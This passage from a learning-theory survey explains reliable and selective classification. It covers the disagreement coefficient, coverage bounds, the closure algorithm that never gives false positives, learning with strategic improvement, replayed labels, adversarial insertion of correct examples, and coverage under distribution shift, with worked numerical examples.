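The usual way to predict coverage comes from active learning, in which a learner sees unlabelled inputs and chooses which labels to request. If all the rules consistent with its data agree about an input, it can infer the label without requesting it. Cohn, Atlas and Ladner used essentially the two-label test for this purpose in 1994. The number of labels such a learner requests depends on how quickly the disagreement region shrinks, and that rate also determines the coverage of a reliable learner.

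*Active Learning via Perfect Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2012) formalizes the connection by reducing active learning to perfect selective classification. If the learner abstains on about 1/m of inputs after m examples, it requests the next label with probability about 1/m, so its total number of requests grows only as log m. *The Relationship Between Agnostic Selective Classification, Active Learning and the Disagreement Coefficient* (Gelbhart and El-Yaniv, 2019) studies the same relationship when no rule in the class is perfect.

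Hanneke introduced the disagreement coefficient in 2007 to measure how quickly the disagreement region shrinks. Let B(h*, r) be the set of rules in H that disagree with the target on at most a fraction r of inputs from D, and let DIS(B) be the disagreement region of a set of rules B. The coefficient is

$$\theta(\varepsilon)=\sup_{r>\varepsilon}\ \frac{\Pr_{x\sim D}\big[x\in \mathrm{DIS}(B(h^*,r))\big]}{r}.$$

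Each rule in B(h*, r) errs on at most a fraction r of inputs, but different rules may err on different inputs. The ratio is the fraction of inputs on which at least one rule errs, divided by r. If the rules all err on roughly the same inputs, the ratio is small.

The coverage bound follows in three steps:

1. With enough training examples, the PAC guarantee for consistent rules holds: with probability at least 1−δ, every rule in the version space errs on at most ε of inputs.
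2. The version space then lies inside B(h*, ε), so its disagreement region lies inside DIS(B(h*, ε)).
3. By the definition of θ, that region has probability at most θ(ε)·r for every r above ε, and so at most θ(ε)·ε.

Hence, with probability at least 1−δ over the sample,

$$\text{coverage}\ \ge\ 1-\theta(\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon .$$

Balcan and colleagues (2023) state the bound for coverage averaged over samples, which subtracts a further δ to allow for unlucky samples. They assume a sample size of order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε². On clean data from a single distribution, the derivation above needs only about 1/ε examples, apart from the VC dimension and logarithmic factors.

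A threshold rule is within r of the target if at most a fraction r of inputs fall between its threshold and the true one. Its threshold can be on either side of the true one, so the disagreement region has probability at most 2r, and θ is at most 2. With 100 examples and δ = 0.05, the PAC bound was 3.7 per cent, so coverage is at least 92.6 per cent. The direct calculation for uniform inputs gave 95.3 per cent, so the bound is fairly tight.

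For intervals with uniform inputs, the coefficient depends on the length w of the target interval. If r is less than w, the rules within r of the target differ from it only by small shifts in its endpoints, and the disagreement region has probability at most 4r. Once r reaches w, the rules within r also include every single-point interval, since each disagrees with the target on a fraction w of the inputs, so the disagreement region is all of [0,1]. θ can therefore be as large as 1/w, which is 1,000 for the interval from 0.500 to 0.501. For a target that is a single point, θ(ε) is 1/ε, and the coverage bound is 1 − 1 = 0. The two arcs also give 1/ε, because a line can cut off a piece of arc of any size around any point.

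Linear classifiers do much better when the inputs are spread evenly. Suppose the inputs are uniform on the unit ball in d dimensions, and H contains the linear separators whose boundary passes through the centre. Hanneke analysed this case in 2007, and the standard bound is θ ≤ π√d. We can derive it geometrically. Each rule has a unit vector w perpendicular to its boundary, and labels x positive when w·x ≥ 0.

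Two rules whose vectors are at an angle α disagree on two opposite wedges that together make up a fraction α/π of the ball. The rules within r of the target are therefore those whose vectors are within an angle πr of the target's vector w*. Such a rule can label x differently from the target only if the direction of x is within an angle πr of the target's boundary. For r below 1/2, the component of that direction along w* is then at most sin(πr) in absolute value, and so at most πr.

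The √d comes from the geometry of high-dimensional balls. A random direction has d components whose squares add up to 1, so each component is typically about 1/√d in size. Most inputs are thus close to the boundary, as measured by angle, when d is large. For d of 3 or more, the probability density of a single component never exceeds √(d/2π). The band of components between −πr and πr therefore has probability at most

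$$2\pi r\cdot\sqrt{\frac{d}{2\pi}}=\sqrt{2\pi d}\;r\approx 2.5\sqrt d\;r ,$$

which is below π√d·r. In two dimensions, the disagreement region has probability exactly 2r, which also satisfies the bound.

In 100 dimensions, π√d is about 31. Guaranteeing that the learner certifies 95 per cent of inputs requires a sample large enough to bring the PAC error down to 0.16 per cent. This takes roughly 31 times as many examples as a PAC error of 5 per cent would require, or somewhat more with the logarithmic factor.

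The ball and the two arcs show that the same type of classifier can have high coverage under one distribution and none under another. A user who doesn't know the distribution can still estimate coverage by running the two-label test on fresh unlabelled inputs from it, because the test doesn't need their true labels. With 1,000 inputs, the estimate is within about 4 percentage points of the learner's coverage on that distribution, with 95 per cent confidence.

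## The closure algorithm: never giving a false positive

The two-label test runs two searches because it has to justify negative answers as well as positive ones. In some applications, only the positive answers need justifying. For example, a lender that loses far more on a bad loan than by turning away a good customer may accept some wrong rejections, provided that every approval is sound. The closure algorithm, which suits this case, labels an input positive only if every rule consistent with the data does so. It labels all other inputs negative, so it never abstains.

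### The smallest rule that fits

We can treat each rule as the set of inputs it labels positive. The intersection of several rules labels an input positive when all of them do. A class is intersection-closed if it contains every such intersection. Thresholds qualify, because the intersection of two threshold rules is the one with the higher threshold. Intervals and axis-aligned rectangles also qualify if the class includes the rule that labels everything negative, which is needed when two of them don't overlap. Convex sets qualify too.

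With an intersection-closed class, the learner can ignore the negative examples. It takes the intersection of all rules in H that contain the positive examples, which is the smallest rule in H that contains them. This is the closure of the positive examples. Since the target is one of the rules in the intersection, the closure lies inside the target and can't contain a negative example. The closure is therefore consistent with the whole sample, and it lies inside every other consistent rule. Writing V(S) for the version space, the learner's output is

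$$h_S(x)=1\iff h(x)=1\ \text{ for every } h\in V(S).$$

The closure algorithm never gives a false positive because, under realizability, the target is in V(S), so h_S(x) = 1 implies h*(x) = 1. This holds for every sample and every input, and therefore under any test distribution. The algorithm's only errors are false negatives, where the target labels an input positive but at least one consistent rule labels it negative.

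In the threshold example, the closure of the positive examples is every input at or above 0.46, so the algorithm labels those inputs positive. Like the ERM rule with the same threshold, it can be wrong about every test input after a shift, but none of its errors are false positives.

The algorithm's positive labels cover exactly the part of the agreement region where the consistent rules all predict positive, so no reliable learner can certify more positives. Its negative labels don't guarantee correctness, because it labels both 0.30 and 0.45 negative even though the consistent rules agree only at 0.30.

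Rectangles show the same behaviour in two dimensions. Let the inputs be points in a square with sides from 0 to 10. The positive examples are (2,3), (3,4), (4,6) and (5,2), and the negative ones are (1,4), (3,1), (4,8) and (7,3). The closure is the rectangle from 2 to 5 horizontally and from 2 to 6 vertically. Consider three test inputs:

- The algorithm labels (5,6) positive, although it has seen no example there. Any rectangle that contains (5,2) and (4,6) also contains this corner, so the label is certain.
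- It labels (6,4) negative, but this may be wrong. The rectangle from 2 to 6 in both directions fits all eight examples and contains (6,4).
- It labels (8,3) negative, and this is certainly right, because any rectangle that contains the positives and (8,3) also contains the negative example at (7,3). The closure algorithm doesn't use that example, so only the two-label test can certify the answer.

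If the target runs from 2 to 6 horizontally and from 2 to 7 vertically, its area is 20 and the closure's is 12. The algorithm then errs on 8 per cent of uniformly distributed inputs.

Natarajan described the method in 1987. Helmbold, Sloan and Warmuth (1990), in *Learning Nested Differences of Intersection-Closed Concept Classes*, used it to build algorithms that learn more complicated rules, such as a rectangle with a smaller rectangle cut out of it. These algorithms are optimal or nearly optimal in the number of examples they need, the total number of mistakes in the worst case and the expected number of mistakes in the first t trials. But the guarantee of no false positives doesn't carry over to rules with holes, because a learner that underestimates the hole labels part of it positive.

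### How many positives it misses

At most four positive examples determine the closure for rectangles: the leftmost, rightmost, lowest and highest. More generally, in any intersection-closed class of VC dimension d, some set of at most d positive examples has the same closure as all the positive examples. No point in a smallest such set lies in the closure of the others, so the closure of each subset contains none of the set's remaining points. The class therefore shatters the set, which means the set has at most d points.

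This gives a bound on the error rate by a standard argument. Draw n+1 examples, leave out one at a time, and run the algorithm on the rest. If the missing example is negative, the algorithm labels it correctly. If it is positive but not in the small set, the closure stays the same and again the label is correct. At most d of the n+1 omissions can lead to an error. A new test input from the same distribution is in the same position as an omitted example, so after n training examples the expected error rate is at most

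$$\frac{d}{n+1}.$$

With 100 examples, this is about 1 per cent for thresholds and 4 per cent for rectangles. A learner that places the threshold midway between the nearest negative and positive examples errs on about 0.5 per cent of uniform inputs on average. Avoiding false positives therefore roughly doubles the error rate for thresholds.

The sample size for a PAC guarantee with confidence 1−δ took longer to settle. Auer and Ortner (2007), in *A New PAC Bound for Intersection-Closed Concept Classes*, proved that the closure algorithm needs at most on the order of (d log d + log(1/δ))/ε examples, and removed the extra log d for many of these classes. In 2015, Darnstädt's *The Optimal PAC Bound for Intersection-Closed Concept Classes* removed it for all of them, reducing the bound to the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε, the general optimum for PAC learning. The closure algorithm reaches this optimum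 with a single rule from H. A majority vote of several rules also reaches it, but the majority can outvote the correct rule, so the vote does not certify its predictions. An arbitrary ERM learner may not reach the optimum, because Auer and Ortner also show that for some intersection-closed classes other consistent learners need an extra factor of log(1/ε) on the d term.

The constants are also manageable. Johny (2026), in *When Does More Correct Data Hurt?*, quotes a bound by Hanneke that limits the error rate to (21d + 16 ln(3/δ))/n with probability at least 1−δ. For rectangles and δ = 0.05, this bound guarantees an error rate of at most 1 per cent with about 15,000 examples. A direct calculation like the one for thresholds, with one strip along each side of the target, shows that about 1,750 are enough.

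The bound on missed positives also gives a lower bound on coverage that does not depend on the disagreement coefficient. Under the training distribution, the certified positives have expected probability of at least Pr[h*(x) = 1] − d/(n+1). For the interval from 0.3 to 0.6 and 100 uniform examples, this is at least 28 per cent of all inputs, out of the 30 per cent that are positive. So when coverage collapses in an intersection-closed class, as it did for very short intervals, most of the inputs without certificates are negative.

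### Classes that are not intersection-closed

The proof that the algorithm gives no false positives works for any class, as long as the learner intersects the consistent rules. But the bound on missed positives needs the class to be intersection-closed. Without that property, the output may also fall outside the class.

Let H contain every union of two intervals. Suppose the positive examples are 0.2, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.8, with no negative example between them. The consistent rules then include [0.2, 0.3] ∪ [0.7, 0.8], {0.2} ∪ [0.3, 0.8], and [0.2, 0.7] ∪ {0.8}. These three rules share only the four examples. Four separate points are not a union of two intervals, so the intersection is not in H. The learner also can't ignore negative examples for this class, because one at 0.5 would force each interval to cover one pair of positives, and the learner could then certify everything from 0.2 to 0.3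 and from 0.7 to 0.8.

More data may not help a learner that must never give a false positive. Suppose the target is positive from 0.25 to 0.75 except at the single point 0.5. A random sample will almost certainly miss that point, so the data don't show where the exception is. The learner therefore has to label every unseen point negative, and its error rate stays at 50 per cent for any sample size. An ERM learner can return something close to the whole interval, with a tiny error rate and a false positive at 0.5.

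Natarajan worked out exactly which classes avoid this problem, and *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents* (Sharma and Sun, 2025) restates his theorem. A PAC learner for H can avoid false positives altogether if and only if H has finite VC dimension and every non-empty sample labelled by a rule in H has a least consistent rule, one that lies inside all the others. Intersection-closed classes have the second property, and so do a few others. One example is a class of two rules on two inputs, where each rule labels a different input positive. The class isn't intersection-closed, because the intersection of the rules labels both inputs negative, but it has the second property because a single example is enough to identify the target.

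### When people improve to meet the classifier

A false negative does less harm if the person it affects can do something about it. *PAC Learning with Improvements* (Attias, Blum and colleagues, 2025) studies people who see the published classifier and can change their features. A person rejected at x moves to an accepted point x′ if one is within reach, and accepted people stay where they are. The change is real, as when a student studies for a test, so the correct label becomes the target's label at x′. The learner errs on a person if its label at the person's final position differs from the target's. If several accepted points are within reach, the paper assumes the person moves to the one that is worst for the learner.

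Closure does well here because everyone who moves to an accepted point ends up truly positive. A missed positive who can reach the accepted region also stops counting as an error. Suppose the true threshold is 0.41, the closure's threshold is 0.46 and people can raise their scores by 0.05. Everyone who starts at 0.41 or above can then reach 0.46, and everyone accepted is qualified, so the error is zero.

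If a learner has false positives, its error can rise when people are able to move. Suppose the true threshold is 0.46 and ERM returns 0.43. When people can't move, the learner errs on 3 per cent of uniform inputs. When they can move by 0.05, those between 0.38 and 0.43 may move to 0.43 and be accepted while still unqualified, which raises the error to 8 per cent.

Attias and colleagues prove that, for thresholds with uniform inputs and a reach of r, a sample large enough for an ordinary error of ε gives an error of at most max(ε − r, 0). With r = 0.05, about 60 examples give zero error in 95 per cent of samples. No finite sample can guarantee zero error here in ordinary PAC learning. They also prove that, for any intersection-closed class of finite VC dimension d, the usual (d + log(1/δ))/ε examples keep the error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the distribution and wherever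 people can move.

Their result for rectangles goes further and subtracts from ε the probability of all rejected inputs that can reach the rectangle. As stated, this subtracts too much, because some of those inputs were truly negative and never counted as errors. In the rectangle example above, the ordinary error was 8 per cent. If people can change each coordinate by 0.5, the inputs that can reach the rectangle also make up 8 per cent, but the error falls only to 4.25 per cent. It reaches zero when people can change each coordinate by 1.

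Linear classifiers are not intersection-closed, because two half-planes usually intersect in a wedge, which is not a half-plane. The learner can still accept exactly the points that all consistent classifiers accept. Attias and colleagues apply this to linear classifiers whose boundaries pass through the centre of a sphere, with inputs that are uniform on the sphere and can move by an angle of up to r. With enough examples, every consistent classifier lies within an angle r of the target. Any true positive can then reach the accepted region by moving towards the middle of the target's positive side, so the error is zero. This requires about (d + log(1/δ))/r examples, up to logarithmic factors.

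Unions of two intervals are again hard to learn. Suppose the target is positive from 0.25 to 0.75 except at one unknown point, and people inside that range can't move but people outside it can move anywhere. A learner that accepts little of the range misses many positives, but if it accepts much more, it may well include the unknown point, and everyone outside could then move there. No learner can bring the expected error below 25 per cent, even though the class is easy to learn when people can't move.

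Sharma and Sun show that a learner that must choose its rule from H can succeed for every distribution and every pattern of movement if and only if H has finite VC dimension and a least consistent rule exists for every sample with at least one negative example. If all the examples are positive, any consistent rule will do, because the target probably labels nearly everyone positive and accepted people don't move. That rule may have false positives, so the result guarantees only a low error rate.

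If the learner may return any rule, it can memorize, labelling positive only the points that appeared as positive examples. This is the closure algorithm for the class of all possible rules. Ordinarily that class can't be learned, but here people who can move to a known positive don't need the rule to label their starting points positive. Sharma and Sun prove that memorization works when a limited number of balls of radius r/2 cover nearly all the positives and each ball contains a reasonable share of them. Suppose the positives are spread evenly over an interval of length 0.5 and r is 0.1. Five balls cover the interval, and 23 positive examples are enough to put one in every ball with 95 per cent confidence, which makes the error zero.

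Attias and colleagues obtain a similar result for networks in which people can move to neighbouring nodes. In a network of 1,000 nodes where every positive node has at least 49 positive neighbours, about 200 random examples give zero error with 95 per cent confidence. The user can't verify this condition without knowing the labels, and it is an open question how a learner could tell that it has enough examples. Most results in both papers bound error rates over a distribution, but Attias and colleagues also prove that the memorizing learner makes no errors anywhere in the network if every positive node is a known positive or has one as a neighbour.

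Experiments on three real datasets and a synthetic one used small neural networks in place of the closure algorithm. Networks trained with a heavier penalty for false positives started with higher error rates, but their error rates fell quickly, in some cases to zero, as people became able to move further. The penalty discourages false positives but does not rule them out, so these networks' predictions come without certificates.

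All of this depends on the improvements being real. If people can fake their features, a rejected applicant who poses as an accepted one is still unqualified. Sharma and Sun point out that if everyone can pose as anyone, a classifier that accepts a single point accepts the whole population. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (Naggita, 2026) studies people who can both improve and fake their features.

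### When past predictions return as labels

So far, all the training labels have come from the target. *Learning in an Echo Chamber* (Dmitriev, Franck and colleagues, 2025) considers a learner whose own earlier predictions return as training labels, as can happen when models train on text or annotations that older models produced. In each round the learner publishes a rule. An adversary then picks an input and shows either its true label or the label that one of the learner's earlier rules gave it. The learner can't tell which. A wrong prediction counts as a mistake only if the adversary showed the true label.

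This version of the closure algorithm starts with the smallest rule and changes it only when an input that the rule labels negative arrives with a positive label. It then adds that input to the rule's positive region and takes the closure. Because the rule only grows, every earlier rule also labelled that input negative, so the positive label can't be a replay and must be true. The algorithm ignores a negative label on an input that the rule now labels positive, because an earlier rule could have produced that label. For an intersection-closed class, the published rule therefore always stays inside the target.

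This caution leads to extra mistakes. For thresholds on the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, binary search ordinarily makes about ten mistakes. With replayed labels, the adversary can present 1,000, then 999 and so on down to 1, all truly positive, and the closure algorithm gets every one wrong. Dmitriev and colleagues prove that no learner can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Binary search fails with replayed labels because it may predict both labels for the same input at different times, while the trustworthy data still allow either. The adversary can then present that input forever, and the learner cannot tell a true label from a replayed one.

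In general, the threshold dimension of the class limits the number of mistakes. This is the largest k for which there are inputs x₁, …, x_k and rules h₀, …, h_k in H such that h_i labels exactly the first i inputs positive. Each mistake adds a new input to those the algorithm labels positive, so a run of mistakes produces such a chain of inputs and rules. The closure algorithm therefore makes at most k mistakes on an intersection-closed class, however long it runs, and this bound too is optimal up to a constant factor. If the inputs are random instead of adversarial, the expected number of mistakes in T rounds is at most of order d log T.

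The method also works for convex sets, although they have infinite VC dimension in two or more dimensions. The closure is the convex hull of the known positives. When inputs are drawn at random from a convex region of the plane with bounded probability density, the expected number of mistakes grows as T^(1/3), and no learner can guarantee slower growth on every such problem.

A learner that must choose its rules from H can succeed in this setting only if H is intersection-closed, or becomes so when the labels of some fixed set of inputs are swapped. Swapping all the labels works for classes closed under unions, but the algorithm then avoids false negatives instead of false positives. No swap works for unions of two intervals, and a learner that must choose its rules from that class can make mistakes in a constant fraction of rounds. Dmitriev and colleagues state their theorems as bounds on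 the number of mistakes, so the theorems do not certify individual labels.

### When an adversary adds correct examples

Extra training data can make a learner less accurate even if every label is correct. Suppose the true threshold is 0.43 and a learner puts its threshold midway between a negative example at 0.40 and a positive one at 0.46, which happens to be exactly right. If someone adds a correctly labelled negative example at 0.42, the midpoint moves to 0.44 and the learner misclassifies 1 per cent of uniformly distributed inputs. The closure's threshold stays at 0.46. An extra positive example at 0.44 would lower that threshold to 0.44 and reduce the closure's error from 3 per cent to 1 per cent.

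Larsen, Pabbaraju and Shetty turned this into a model in which an adversary reads a random sample of n examples and adds any number of correctly labelled ones. The learner receives them all in shuffled order. Mehrotra proved that for some classes of VC dimension d ≥ 2, every learner's expected error in this model is at least of order (d/n)·log(n/d), a logarithmic factor more than on clean data.

Johny calls a learner insertion-stable if the order of the examples doesn't matter to it and correct additions can only shrink the set of inputs on which it errs. The closure algorithm is insertion-stable. Correct additions can only reduce the set of consistent rules, so the intersection of those rules stays the same or grows, and the algorithm misses the same positives or fewer. Johny proves both this and the absence of false positives input by input. For every sample, the error rate after the additions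 is therefore at most the error rate after training on the original n examples alone. Knowing the sample gives the adversary no advantage, and every error bound for clean data still holds, including d/(n+1) for intersection-closed classes.

The VC dimension alone does not determine whether a class is vulnerable. Johny compares two classes of VC dimension 2. The first contains the rules that label at most two inputs positive, and Johny bounds the closure algorithm's expected error on it by 76/n. Mehrotra built the second from finite geometries, and every learner's expected error on it can be as high as ln(en)/(30n). This exceeds 76/n only when n is greater than e^2279, so the comparison concerns asymptotic rates and has no bearing on samples of realistic size.

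Like other kinds of stability, insertion-stability does not guarantee accuracy, since a learner that always returns the same rule is insertion-stable. The protection also ends if even one negative input is falsely labelled positive, because the closure then extends outside the target.

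## How often the learner can answer when the test distribution changes

Balcan and colleagues (2023) point out that a reliable learner's certificates stay correct under any test distribution Q if the same target function labels both training and test inputs. A shift from the training distribution P to Q can change only the coverage, the fraction of inputs on which the learner can answer.

Classifiers that abstain when their own confidence is low can keep giving wrong answers when the test distribution changes, because their confidence can stay high. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) tested some on photographs with increasing amounts of corruption, and on cancer-detection images from a hospital system that had supplied no training data. As the shift grew, abstaining became less effective at filtering out mistakes, and the classifiers gave wrong answers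 with high confidence. A reliable learner would answer less often instead, but nobody yet knows how to run one efficiently for neural networks, as Balcan and colleagues acknowledge.

According to *Learning When to Stop* (2026), any guarantee that holds under arbitrary shift must either make structural assumptions or let the learner abstain on some inputs. The reliable learner does both, since it assumes realizability and can abstain.

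### Measuring closeness under P and disagreement under Q

Balcan and colleagues measure coverage after a shift by the probability that the learner certifies a random input from Q after training on m random examples from P:

$$\Pr_{S\sim P^m,\;x\sim Q}\big[a_S(x)=1\big].$$

They call this the P→Q reliable correctness. To bound it, they adapt the disagreement coefficient. Let B_P(h*, r) be the set of rules in H that disagree with the target on at most a fraction r of inputs from P. The P→Q disagreement coefficient is

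$$\Theta_{P\to Q}(\varepsilon)=\sup_{r>\varepsilon}\ \frac{\Pr_{x\sim Q}\big[x\in \mathrm{DIS}(B_P(h^*,r))\big]}{r}.$$

The set of rules depends on P because the training examples come from P and are unlikely to rule out a rule that differs from the target only on inputs that are rare under P. The probability in the numerator depends on Q because the learner abstains where the remaining rules disagree, and Q determines how often test inputs fall there. When Q equals P, this quantity is the ordinary disagreement coefficient.

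Their main theorem on shift applies to a class of VC dimension d and a sample of at least (c/ε²)(d + ln(1/δ)) examples, where c is a constant. It gives

$$\text{coverage under }Q\ \ge\ 1-\Theta_{P\to Q}(\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon-\delta .$$

The proof follows the one for the ordinary coefficient. With probability at least 1−δ over the sample, the version space lies inside B_P(h*, ε), so the learner abstains only inside DIS(B_P(h*, ε)). The only change is to measure this region under Q, where its probability is at most Θε by the definition of Θ. Samples for which the version space is not inside the ball lower the average coverage by at most δ. The proof uses Q only to measure the region, so P and Q need not resemble each other.

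As with the ordinary coefficient, a sample size that grows as 1/ε, apart from logarithmic factors, is enough when the data are realizable. The 1/ε² comes from a uniform convergence result that controls every rule in H, including those with many errors on the sample. But the proof needs this control only for rules with no errors. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, quote an inequality from Vapnik and Chervonenkis that is stronger for such rules. With high probability, every rule that agrees with the target on all n examples satisfies

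$$\Pr_{x\sim P}[h(x)\ne h^*(x)]\ \le\ C\left(\frac dn\log\frac nd+\frac1n\log\frac1\delta\right)$$

for some constant C and n larger than d. The right-hand side falls to ε once n is of order (d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. For thresholds, the direct calculation gives 369 examples for ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. The theorem's formula gives about 40,000, multiplied by c.

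### The same training data under three test distributions

Suppose the target's threshold is 0.5 and P is uniform on [0,1]. A threshold rule disagrees with the target on the inputs between its threshold and 0.5. B_P(h*, r) therefore contains the rules with thresholds from 0.5−r to 0.5+r, and their disagreement region is the interval between those two values.

| Test distribution Q | Probability of the disagreement region, for small r | Θ at ε = 0.01 | Coverage bound | Average coverage with 369 examples |
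|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on [0,1], the same as P | 2r | 2 | 0.98 − δ | 99.5% |
| Uniform on [0.4, 0.6] | 10r | 10 | 0.90 − δ | 97.3% |
| Every input equal to 0.5 | 1 | 100 | Below zero | 0% |

The last column is calculated from the average gap between the largest negative and the smallest positive example, which is 2/370. In the second row, Q is five times as dense around the threshold, so the learner abstains five times as often.

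The bound in the third row guarantees no coverage, and the learner does in fact abstain. A uniform training sample almost never contains exactly 0.5, so this input almost always falls between the nearest negative and positive examples. More data from P would not help, but a single labelled example from Q would raise coverage to 100 per cent.

If no set of inputs is more than M times as likely under Q as under P, then Θ is at most M times the ordinary coefficient for P. In the second row, M is 5 and the ordinary coefficient is 2, which gives a bound of exactly 10.

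Coverage can also be low when Q is spread evenly but P has few inputs near the threshold, as when a hospital's records contain few borderline cases. Suppose the target threshold is 0.5, P has density 4|x − 0.5| on [0,1], and Q is uniform. A threshold at distance s from 0.5 disagrees with the target on 2s² of P, so the disagreement region has probability √(2r) under Q. At ε = 0.01, the learner may abstain on up to 14 per cent of inputs from Q, compared with 2 per cent of inputs from P. Halving the 14 per cent requires dividing ε by four, which takes about four times as many examples.

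The shift helps in the reverse case, where P is uniform on [0.4, 0.6] and Q is uniform on [0, 1]. At ε = 0.01, the disagreement region has probability 0.4 per cent under Q, compared with 2 per cent after training on the same number of examples from Q itself. A user who can choose the training inputs would therefore do better to choose them near the suspected boundary.

The coefficient doesn't reflect this advantage, because it is the largest ratio over all r above ε. At r = 0.5, every threshold outside [0.4, 0.6] also qualifies, so the disagreement region becomes all of [0,1] and the ratio jumps from 0.4 to 2. A similar jump occurs in an example from Balcan and colleagues, in which P is uniform on [−½, ½], Q is uniform on [−1, 1] and the target's threshold is 0. They give the coefficient as 1, which is the ratio for r below ½, but the coefficient is 2 for the class of all thresholds. In such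 cases it is better to use the probability of DIS(B_P(h*, ε)) under Q directly.

### Linear separators in many dimensions

Now let H be the linear separators in d dimensions whose boundary passes through the origin. Balcan and colleagues first consider P uniform on a sphere of radius 1 and Q uniform on a sphere of radius 2 with the same centre. No training input can occur as a test input, but these separators classify an input only by its direction, and directions have the same distribution on both spheres. The P→Q coefficient therefore equals the ordinary one, which is at most π√d.

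Their more general results require P and Q to be isotropic, meaning that both have mean zero and the identity matrix as covariance. A density is log-concave if its logarithm is a concave function, as for Gaussians and for uniform distributions on convex sets. It is β-log-concave if it may fall short of that condition by a factor of up to e^β. If P is β₁-log-concave and Q is β₂-log-concave, with both numbers at most 1/(56⌈log₂(d+1)⌉), then

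$$\Theta_{P\to Q}(\varepsilon)=O\!\left(d^{\frac12+\frac{\beta_2}{2\ln 2}}\,\log\frac d\varepsilon\right).$$

Because β₂ has to be so small, its part of the exponent contributes a factor of less than 1.01, so the coefficient grows essentially as √d·log(d/ε). Ignoring the hidden constant, the coefficient is about 115 for d = 100 and ε = 0.001, and the learner would abstain on up to 11.5 per cent of inputs.

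The proof resembles the earlier one for the ball. If a rule disagrees with the target on at most a fraction r of P, the angle between their boundaries is at most a constant times r. The two rules can then disagree only on inputs close to the target's boundary or far from the origin, where even a small angle separates the boundaries widely. Log-concavity limits the probability of both kinds of input under Q.

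Fatter tails put more inputs far from the origin. Balcan and colleagues cover some of these with s-concave distributions for negative s, whose density can fall off as slowly as a power of the distance. For −1/(2d+3) ≤ s < 0 and a nearly log-concave P, they obtain

$$\Theta_{P\to Q}(\varepsilon)=O\!\left(\frac{2(1+ds)}{1+(d+2)s}\cdot\frac{\varepsilon^{-q}-1}{q}\cdot\sqrt d\right),\qquad q=\frac{-s}{1+ds}.$$

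As s approaches zero, the expression in brackets becomes 2√d·ln(1/ε). At ε = 0.01, the heaviest tails the theorem allows raise it by a factor of about 2.7 in two dimensions, but by only 4 per cent in 100 dimensions. The allowed range of s shrinks as d grows, so in high dimensions the theorem covers only distributions that are close to log-concave.

These two theorems let the shape of the distribution change, but not its centre or spread. For a shift of the mean by a vector μ, a further theorem of Balcan and colleagues gives coverage of at least

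$$1-2\lVert\mu\rVert-\tilde O(\sqrt d\,\varepsilon)$$

with probability at least 1−δ, where the last term hides logarithmic factors. If the mean moves by 0.3, this bound can't exceed 40 per cent however large the sample is.

A small change to the proof removes that limit. The proof widens the band around the target's boundary by ‖μ‖ on each side, which produces the term 2‖μ‖. But the band in which consistent rules disagree stays in place when the mean moves. For an isotropic log-concave distribution, a band of width b has probability at most b wherever the mean lies. The shift matters only because it can take inputs further from the origin, where the band is wider. The loss of coverage is then of order √d·ε + ε‖μ‖, up to logarithmic factors, and goes to zero as the sample grows.

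### Smooth boundaries

Balcan and colleagues also consider curved boundaries. The inputs are points in [0,1]^(d+1), and a rule's boundary is the graph of a function of the first d coordinates. The function has smoothness of order α, which roughly means that its derivatives up to that order are bounded, and α must exceed d. The theorem also needs a smooth function g such that P has density at least a·g everywhere and Q has density at most b·g. Then

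$$\Theta_{P\to Q}(\varepsilon)=O\!\left(b\,a^{-\frac{\alpha}{d+\alpha}}\,\varepsilon^{-\frac{d}{d+\alpha}}\right).$$

The loss of coverage, Θε, therefore shrinks as ε^(α/(d+α)). For d = 1 and α = 2, an ε of 0.001 gives a loss of about 1 per cent, ignoring constants. If α is only just above d, the loss shrinks roughly as √ε, which gives about 3 per cent for the same ε.

Under the condition on the densities, Q is never more than b/a times as dense as P, so P and Q, unlike the two spheres, can't have separate supports. Data from one part of the space constrain a hyperplane everywhere, but a flexible boundary can bend in a region without training data.

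The coverage theorem does not directly apply to this class, because the class has infinite VC dimension and the theorem's required sample size is therefore infinite. Given any number of points at the same height, small bumps can take the boundary above some and below the others. If P also has bounded density, standard covering arguments for smooth functions show that roughly ε^(−(1+d/α)) examples are enough to bring every consistent rule within ε of the target. This is more than 1/ε but fewer than 1/ε².

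### Bounds based on the distance between P and Q

Research on domain adaptation, which studies how to transfer a classifier from one distribution to another, usually bounds the error rate under Q by a distance between P and Q. A common choice is the HΔH-divergence, which *Generalization Bounds for Domain Adaptation* (2013) writes in a form equivalent to

$$d(P,Q)=\sup_{g,g'\in H}\Big|\Pr_{x\sim P}[g(x)\neq g'(x)]-\Pr_{x\sim Q}[g(x)\neq g'(x)]\Big| .$$

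For every rule h in H, the error rate then satisfies

$$\mathrm{err}_Q(h)\ \le\ \mathrm{err}_P(h)+d(P,Q)+\lambda,$$

where λ is the lowest sum of the two error rates that any single rule achieves. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) describes a bound of this type as the foundation of many adaptation methods, and points out that adaptation is hopeless if λ is large. Under realizability λ is zero, since the target makes no errors on either distribution. The discrepancy distance extends the idea to other measures of error, and as *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes, the two distances can coincide.

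If P is uniform on [0,1] and Q is uniform on [0.4, 0.6], the thresholds 0.4 and 0.6 disagree on all of Q but only 20 per cent of P, so the divergence is 0.8. For a rule that errs on 1 per cent of P, the upper bound on error under Q is 81 per cent, and more training data can lower that bound only to 80 per cent. The rule's true error rate under Q is at most 5 per cent.

If P and Q occupy two disjoint balls, a hyperplane can separate them. Balcan and colleagues point out that the total variation distance, the H-divergence and the discrepancy distance then all reach their maximum of 1, so the error bounds are vacuous. A class-based divergence can still be zero when the supports are disjoint, as with the two concentric spheres, where any two separators through the centre disagree on the same fraction of both distributions, so d(P,Q) = 0. Hanneke and Kpotufe use this example to argue against measures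 that ignore the hypothesis class, such as density ratios, which are undefined or infinite there.

Even when the divergence is 1, coverage can be anything from none to complete. Take two cases with the target's threshold at 0.5:

- P is uniform on [0.4, 0.6] and Q is uniform on [0, 0.3]. A single negative training example lets the learner certify every input from Q, and ten examples include at least one with probability 99.9 per cent.
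- P is uniform on [0,1] except for a gap from 0.45 to 0.55, and Q is uniform on [0.48, 0.52]. No training example ever falls in the gap, so coverage is zero for every sample size.

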